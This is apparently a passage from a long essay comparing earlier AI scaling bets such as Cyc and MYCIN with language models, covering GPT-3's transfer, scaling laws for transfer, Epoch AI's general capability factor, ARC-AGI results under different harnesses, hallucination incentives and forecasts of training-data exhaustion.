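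GPT-3's abilities were also uneven. It solved 65 per cent of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, on which applicants averaged 57 per cent. But it did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and no version of GPT-3, whatever its size, could restore a word spelled backwards.

### Whether GPT-3 had seen the tasks before

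Text from the web may contain test questions and their answers. OpenAI tried to remove these before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team therefore rescored each benchmark using only questions with no detectable overlap with the training text, and most scores barely changed. They also searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating, though badly, rather than recalling sums.

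It is harder to say whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one it had met in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left this open and thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, since 64 sentences in a prompt are far too few to learn Romanian from. Removing stray symbols is an artificial task, and the web probably contains few examples of it, so GPT-3 may have learned it from the prompt.

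The translation scores also followed the make-up of the training text, which was 93 per cent English. GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English but only 21.0 in the other direction, more than 17 points behind the best system. (OpenAI suspected that the method of cutting text into tokens, designed for English, was partly to blame.)

For the comparison with earlier bets, it is nearly as impressive for GPT-3 to recognise a task as to learn it. Unlike Google's older translation systems, GPT-3 had no training step designed for translation, and picked it up while learning to predict text in general.

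### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained some transformers only on Python code, and others on English text first and then Python. For each pretrained model, they calculated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They trained one pretrained model, with 40 million parameters, on 300,000 characters of Python. Without pretraining, it would have needed about a thousand times as much.

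Where Python was scarce, this formula fitted their results:

T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × N^0.38

T is the number of characters of Python that pretraining replaces, F is the number the model is trained on afterwards, and N is the model's parameter count. For the model just described, the formula gives a T of about 140 million characters, or nearly 500 times F, so it can be wrong by a factor of two. Multiplying N by ten multiplies T by 2.4. Increasing F also raises T, but much less than proportionally, so pretraining matters most when there is little data for the task.

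When Python data was plentiful, pretraining could hurt performance. The smallest pretrained models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 100 times as much Python data as the Python-only models needed to approach their best performance. The team called this "ossification" and thought that large models might behave differently.

Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3, for which pretraining on English would be worth about 370 million characters of Python, and pretraining on an equal mix of English and other programming languages about 4.1 billion. These estimates are speculative because the largest models in the experiment were about a hundredth of GPT-3's size. They suggest that learning from English text transfers to code, but that including other programming languages makes pretraining worth about ten times as much.

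The English text can't have contained enough Python to explain the models' performance, although stray code may have contributed something. Explaining it would have required hidden Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text, so the team added that amount as a test. If the same amount had already been there, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5 times.

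A different formula appears in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024):

L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the task, p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the number of task examples, and the other letters are constants. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but does not change G. If G and A are equal, unlimited pretraining removes only half of the loss above E, and only more task examples can reduce the rest. If G is much larger than A, pretraining hardly helps.

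Both formulas describe loss, which is an unreliable guide to ability, and the 2021 experiment covered only one target language. But nobody had anything comparable for Cyc. Lenat believed that an assertion entered for one purpose would be useful for others, and his evidence was a percentage from a single customer's project.

### One factor behind many scores

If one language model beats another on a mathematics benchmark, it will probably also beat it on a coding benchmark. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same field and still 0.68 for pairs from different fields.

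Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The best sum accounted for about half of that variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second sum was borderline statistically significant, and the others looked like noise.

This single factor is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which began with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports the addition of seven more. The index gives each model one number, C, and Epoch AI relates it to the score on each benchmark by a logistic curve of this form:

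score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how steeply scores rise. A model with C equal to D should score 50 per cent. Because all the benchmarks share a scale, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the old model fails every current benchmark and the new one gets full marks on the old ones.

A general factor is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. Abilities can correlate across models without any transfer. If each new model trains on more mathematics, code and law than the last, scores in all three will rise together even if learning one never helps with another. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart will rank in the same order on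 almost any benchmark.

The number of factors isn't settled either. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one analysis in 2023 found three and another found only one, partly because researchers test different sets of models.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. Under the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Under the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. The second weighted sum slightly favours the contingent explanation. It was highest for models that were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced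 mathematics.

### Accuracy follows the frequency of text

The contingent explanation fits a long-standing objection that a language model seems general only because its training text covers so much. If the objection is right, the model should do worse on tasks and answers that are rare in that text, even when they are no harder than common ones.

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested language models on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers. If each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, the same mechanical rule decodes a string of unrelated words as easily as an ordinary sentence. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an improbable sequence of words.

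This happens because the model in effect multiplies two probabilities, as older translation systems did. One measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher, and the other measures how likely that answer is as English. If the model could apply the cipher with certainty, only one candidate would fit, and its likelihood as English would not matter. When a few letters are uncertain, the model tends to produce the more common sentence.

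McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to make errors, so these figures don't represent typical performance, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The lower figure is also evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because a system that could only reproduce familiar text would score close to zero on improbable word sequences, and GPT-4 got about one in eight exactly right. It had learned something of the general procedure, but applied it unreliably and relied on familiarity where the procedure fell short.

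### Puzzles that people find easy

Epoch AI suggested choosing between the deep and contingent explanations by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual for language models and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. The ARC-AGI benchmarks come close to such a test, because their designers try to make every puzzle new to the solver.

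Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and in September OpenAI's own table listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.0 per cent.

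ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rules. The player gets no instructions and must find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved every game. At launch, the score for each level was

(human actions / model actions)²

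with a maximum of 1, where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that took 20 actions where the person took 10 would get 25 per cent for that level, and one that took 100 would get 1 per cent. A very low score therefore doesn't mean that a model solved almost nothing.

The best models still did badly. After ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, revised its results in April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto contrasts that score with the model's success on research mathematics and asks how a model that could work on open problems could lose more than nine in ten games that people beat fairly easily.

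Part of the answer was memory. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the same model can score very differently with different ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. From one turn to the next, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down.
- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses memory features that the model's developer supplies. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

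| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 38.3 per cent is OpenAI's own result, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the official 7.8 per cent. The two scores may not come from the same games, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a tripling and 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8.

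On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, mixes results from the two harnesses.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, so it probably failed on the Standard harness more often because it lost track of its earlier reasoning than because it couldn't work out the answer.

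Some harnesses solve the puzzle for the model. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness people had designed for it, then zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, responding to OpenAI's result for Sol, ruled out such harnesses but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for this benchmark.

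Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they could win, and acknowledges that this was wrong. Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it made up as it played. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism and the second is a length.

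### How new the puzzles were

The games that ARC Prize used for these scores are private, but their format has been public since March, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. The Decoder says this could plausibly explain part of Opus 5's gain, although Anthropic has not said how it achieved the gain.

Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence for this. On Witness, Opus 5 tied with two other models and improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A similar test of Astra would be valuable, since its score of 99.9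 per cent could reflect either general skill at unfamiliar problems or skill at unfamiliar games of a familiar type.

Even the second would be considerable transfer, because an expert system or a table of counts made for one game would be useless in the next. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a limited set of actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of the work people do has none of these features.

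### A difference in kind, with limits

Language models have a breadth that no earlier scaling bet had. GPT-3 could attempt dozens of tasks with the same parameters and a different prompt for each, whereas Cyc, ICOT's machines and Google's n-gram models all needed separate work for each new field or product. This breadth makes language models different in kind even from the earlier speech and translation systems, which also learned from data.

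GPT-3 did not show that scale alone would extend this breadth indefinitely. Brown and colleagues, who included Amodei and Sutskever, expected that scaling up text prediction would probably "hit limits" and need to be combined with another approach. They suggested goals learned from people, reinforcement learning and training on images. Developers have since added all three, so the later ARC results are evidence for scale combined with these methods.

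It is still uncertain how much of each improvement comes without training data chosen for it. If the deep explanation is right, better training in mathematics or coding should also improve a model's performance in fields that its developers neglected. If the contingent explanation is right, developers can still make models better at nearly everything, but they must supply suitable training data for each ability. In that case, Epoch AI expects broad improvement to last only as long as growth and investment keep funding it. The scaling bet would then resemble Lenat's in one way, because reaching AGI would depend on covering most of what people do, one field at a time.

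## MYCIN and ChatGPT: how each fails outside what it knows

Language models hallucinate, stating falsehoods fluently and confidently, and sceptics often treat this as a new form of the brittleness for which expert systems became notorious. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, described brittle programs as hard to extend beyond the range their designers had in mind and usually unable to recognise their own limits. If hallucination has the same cause, language models cover more subjects than expert systems did but still fail in the same way outside them.

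### Wrong advice from sound rules

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took his main example from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and infections of the blood. Within that field it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. It had about 500 rules, several of which appear in a description by van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Here are three of them in simplified form:

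```
RULE036  IF   the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic
         THEN it is Bacteroides (0.6)
RULE032  IF   the culture came from a sterile site
         AND  the organism is not a contaminant
         THEN the organism indicates significant disease (0.9)
RULE090  IF   the infection and the organism's identity are known
         AND  the organism indicates significant disease
         THEN the organism needs treatment (1.0)
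```

The number after each conclusion is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true.

MYCIN works backward from its goal of finding the organisms that need treatment. It starts with RULE090 and searches for rules that could establish each of its conditions, which leads it to RULE032 and RULE036. When no rule can supply a fact, it prompts the doctor for it. If the doctor reports a Gram-negative, rod-shaped, anaerobic organism from a blood culture, RULE036 fires and identifies the organism as Bacteroides. Blood is normally sterile, so if other rules find no contamination, RULE032 fires, then RULE090, and MYCIN chooses a drug.

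Each condition in MYCIN's rules checks one entry in the case record, and none checks whether the case belongs to MYCIN's field. McCarthy told the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

MYCIN couldn't detect this because it had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. No rule could therefore compare how fast the drug worked with how fast the disease killed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, add that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, and that the limits of such programs' knowledge are often unstated.

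McCarthy also told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and MYCIN accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter by the program's builders, reports this in a footnote. It also prints a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which the builders had added to stop MYCIN from asking pointless questions. To catch the contradiction, MYCIN would also have needed a rule that amniotic fluid comes from pregnant patients and a step that compared the two conclusions.

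MYCIN detected one kind of unfamiliar input. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that wasn't in its vocabulary, it returned "unrecognized response". But it had no way to reject an unsuitable case described in words from its vocabulary.

The certainty factors didn't show whether MYCIN's rules suited the case at all, because each one applied to a single fact or conclusion about the case, such as an organism's identity or whether it indicated significant disease. They also became less informative as evidence accumulated. Each rule in favour of a conclusion closes a fraction of the remaining gap to certainty, so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Thirteen rules with a factor of only 0.3 give 1 − 0.7¹³, or 0.99. MYCIN's builders warned that if too many rules applied at once, small pieces of evidence would push every hypothesis to that level.

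The rusty car with measles is a weaker example than McCarthy's, because Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote only, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, that a skin-disease program "might decide" a rusty car had measles. Lenat exaggerated when he said in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, that if you asked MYCIN to treat a broken bicycle, it would tell you which kind of meningitis the bicycle had. MYCIN asked all the questions, so a user would have had to describe the bicycle as a patient.

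Lenat and Feigenbaum give a more useful general description. They say expert systems perform well within a range of problems and fail abruptly outside it, whereas people handle a broader range and get worse more gradually beyond it. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on an analogy with leaking pipes, and finally on hitting the device. Lenat intended Cyc to supply this kind of fallback.

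### How rare facts lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes such errors to two stages of training.

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model can be used as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and as an error otherwise. The base model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a classifier can only guess at those missing from its training data, and a base model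 will therefore generate false statements about them.

The share of birthday statements in the training text that appear only once can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about a birthday it has never read. This follows from a method devised by Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. A base model that answers those questions as readily as the others will get 364 out of 365 of them wrong. The birthdays that appear once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may well have memorised them.

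In full, the result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. It holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With s at 20 per cent and δ at zero, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of 19 per cent. A million give less than 8 per cent, so the popular version of the result, that the error rate is at least s, is accurate only for very large collections.

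A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are right 70 per cent of the time. δ is a weaker measure of calibration, taken at a single threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. So the low loss that scaling laws forecast comes with some errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid errors but would be very bad at predicting text.

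This minimum applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator and declined every other question. It would be narrow, like MYCIN, but it would detect when a question fell outside what it covered.

The theory also simplifies what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its result about one-off facts still assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the answers have no pattern. Those assumptions fit birthdays better than medicine or law, where a model can often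 work out something it hasn't read.

Some errors have other causes and can be fixed by changing the model's design or training. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back. It therefore gets at least half of its answers wrong when the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A model that takes in more words avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it reads tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, got the count right by spelling the word out first.

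### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave partial credit.

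They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Declining to answer scores zero, so answering is better only when its expected score is positive. Multiplying that inequality by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table shows the expected score at three levels of confidence.

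| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

In results that OpenAI published alongside the paper, the scoring method changes which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly, got 75 per cent wrong and declined 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly, got 26 per cent wrong and declined 52 per cent. Ordinary scoring puts the older model ahead by two points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the older model scores −51 and the newer one −4.

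Newer models have not always hallucinated less. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o1 hallucinated on 16 per cent of questions and its successor o3 on 33 per cent, although o3 also gave more correct answers. In its 2025 system card, OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53 per cent, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. These results show that a model can answer more questions correctly without guessing less. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are better evidence about the effect of incentives than about present error rates.

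### Familiar problems with small changes

A model that solves a familiar problem but fails when the problem is changed slightly would be a closer parallel to MYCIN's trouble with cholera than hallucinated birthdays, which are answers to ordinary questions. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus told Hoffmann that a paper by six Apple researchers had shown this kind of failure and confirmed what he had found with small networks in 1998.

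*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Scores varied across versions and usually fell, though GPT-4o's average fell by less than a point. A second test added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o's score fell by about 32 points on this test, and the largest drop was about 65.

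The first result is weak evidence against the best models, since a fall of less than a point could be due to chance. The second is stronger, but it lacks a comparison with people. Pupils learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, so some of them would probably also subtract the small kiwis.

Apple's second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), tested models trained to reason at length on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs, and near that point the models began to reason less. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in a river-crossing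 puzzle. The researchers suggested that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings.

In reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three have no solution, yet the study counted each failure against the models. He also objected to making models write out every move. A tower of n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. When he asked for a program that would print the moves instead, models produced one that worked.

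The first objection is decisive for the impossible puzzles. The second only partly succeeds, because the models began to fail well below their output limits, and because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks. But a sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete ten discs correctly about 36 per cent of the time, and fifteen discs almost never. MYCIN's error on cholera was different, because the program followed its rules perfectly and would have given the same bad advice every time.

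Training models to reason has reduced this kind of failure. The irrelevant remarks lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 17.5 points, a little over half of GPT-4o's drop. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026. Unless its developers trained it on similar games, that result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models fail whenever a problem differs from their training data.

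### What triggers each failure, and what reduces it

MYCIN was reliable within its field but failed when the right answer depended on something outside its vocabulary, such as how quickly cholera kills. Language models can hallucinate even on familiar kinds of questions, since Kalai and colleagues derive their minimum error rate for questions of the same kind as those in the training data. They list unfamiliar inputs as a separate cause of error, with the example of a model that answers wrongly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A language model can therefore get an obscure person's birthday wrong even though the kind of question is familiar, and can also get a question about kiwis wrong because an odd remark makes it less familiar.

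MYCIN also had no information about whether a case suited it, so no change to its output could have revealed when one didn't. A language model has some information about its own reliability. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, though the match was worse afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite research that found signs of uncertainty in models' internal activity. A chatbot's user may get the same confident sentence whether or not the model is uncertain, but developers can train the model to report its uncertainty. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that such training can greatly reduce wrong answers.

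Repairing MYCIN was precise and slow. A doctor could ask WHY MYCIN had requested a fact or HOW it had reached a conclusion, and see the rules involved. An expert could then correct the faulty rule or write a new one that applied to the case that had gone wrong, but this didn't fix the next unforeseen case. The builders conceded that they were always tempted to add more rules before reconsidering the whole framework, and so would be slow to correct its basic limitations. Nobody can find and edit a rule that made a language model give a false birthday. Developers instead change the training or the scoring, let the model search for documents, or have it reason for longer. These repairs improve many answers at once, including ones that nobody has checked, but a particular error can still return. If a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

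Adding rules would not have fixed MYCIN's failures outside its field. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many narrow tasks need between 50 and 1,000 rules to perform competently, and about as many again to get most of the way to full expertise. Beyond that, more rules about the same field add little and do not help with cases outside it. Users already had to answer 50 or 60 questions in each MYCIN consultation, and the number grew as rules were added.

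Scale helps language models more, but unevenly. A larger collection of text can lower the minimum error rate because it repeats more facts and includes some that were missing before. A larger network trained on the same text can't lower that minimum, which holds for any learning method, but it does help with errors that come from patterns the model has learned poorly, such as those in grammar or arithmetic. Whether a model declines to answer when it should depends mostly on what its developers reward.

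### One fault or two

Marcus argues that all these errors occur because neural networks approximate the way people use language without learning the abstract rules behind it. As a result, he says, they do well near their training data and break down far from it. He cites river-crossing puzzles in which models propose absurd extra steps, and attributes this to their having no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. He also thinks an instruction such as "don't hallucinate" fails because a system without abstract concepts can't check its output against one. Hill, in her Communications of the ACM column, likens the "sterility" of expert systems to language models' "startling departures from truth", although she allows that language may hold more than facts and logic did.

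Bobrow and colleagues complained that MYCIN had no model of disease, and Marcus's complaint about boats is much like theirs. Both MYCIN and ChatGPT can give a wrong answer in the same form as a right one.

But Marcus's explanation doesn't fit the birthday errors. A person who understands perfectly what a birthday is still can't work out a stranger's, so better concepts would not supply the date. The person would admit not knowing it. A language model's error is to answer at all, and Kalai and colleagues can explain that by how developers train and score it. If they are right, changing the scoring would change the behaviour, whereas no scoring rule could have made MYCIN flag its advice on cholera as unreliable.

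Hallucination about arbitrary facts is therefore a different fault from brittleness, and easier to treat. The kiwi problem better illustrates what language models share with MYCIN, because the model had all the facts it needed but misjudged which mattered. MYCIN made that mistake whenever the deciding fact lay outside its rules. Language models make it less predictably, and reasoning models have made it less often, so by the test of causes the difference is one of degree.

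## Web text and hired experts: whether learning removed the knowledge bottleneck

Most of MYCIN's rules came from doctors' knowledge. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) listed acquiring such knowledge, representing it, and reasoning from it among the main technical problems in building expert systems. Researchers came to call the first of these the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because turning people's knowledge into rules was so slow and expensive that it limited what the programs could do.

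A "knowledge engineer" had to interview or test an expert and state compactly what the expert understood, but for many tasks there was no expert to interview. *Learning linear causal models*, a textbook chapter, points out that a program built on probabilities instead of rules had the same difficulty acquiring knowledge.

Pretraining seemed to end the bottleneck, because people had already written the text of the web and nobody had to label it. A developer can collect trillions of tokens of this text, whereas Cyc's staff entered assertions one at a time.

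But the supply of text is limited, and text leaves out a lot of what experts know. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of financial models in Excel. A developer may have plenty of finished spreadsheets to train on, but the spreadsheets don't show the steps an analyst took to build them. Cyc's team had found a similar gap in encyclopedias. AI companies now pay experts to supply the missing knowledge, so the bottleneck may have returned at a later stage of training.

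### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024, estimated the stock of public text from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on an average page and four bytes to a token:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each figure.

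They then adjusted for quality and repeated use. Experiments with filtering suggested that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is worth training on. But a model can train on the same text several times, which they judged to be worth three to five times as much text. With middle values of 20 per cent and four times, the adjustments nearly cancel out, and 510 trillion tokens become an effective stock of about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 revision, gives about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

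The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, they would grow 40-fold in a little over four years, by 2028. The full forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, which also allows for limits on computing power, has a median of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used up the stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 2,500 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. The stock would run out about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than the scaling laws recommend, as many do because smaller models are cheaper to run.

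When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays its exhaustion by less than ten months, so errors in estimating its size matter fairly little. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even adding the contents of closed social networks and private messages would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and they considered such use a grave violation of privacy.

The forecast is hard to check against later training sets. The largest set Villalobos and colleagues listed was the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Their trend implies that the largest sets will reach nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026. LeCun's figure of 20 trillion is much lower, but it describes a typical large model. OpenAI and Google didn't publish the sizes of their training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

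A data shortage can also affect progress long before usable text runs out. Forethought judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It thinks a lack of good internet text held progress back in 2025, although new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

### Repeated and synthetic text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on the same text more than once. According to Villalobos and colleagues, they found that either repeating text or adding computer code could make up for the loss of as much as 75 per cent of the text. They put the greatest possible gain from repetition at between 3 and 15 times the original text, but each further pass adds less, and reaching the upper figure would waste a great deal of compute. Repetition can't postpone the forecast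 date of 2028, because the estimate of the effective stock already accounts for it.

Models can also write training text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate, they would produce 36.5 trillion words a year, which is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But synthetic text can lose some of the variety of the human text it imitates.

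Suppose one human-written sentence in a thousand contains a certain idiom. A model learns this frequency exactly and then writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the idiom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If the idiom is missing, the successor can't learn it from this text or pass it on. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training on model output made later output more uniform and less realistic. Banko and Brill's programs had also got worse after training on too many of their own labels.

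Keeping human text in the training data reduces the problem. Forethought reports that, with current methods, purely synthetic data still often gives worse results than a mix that includes some human data.

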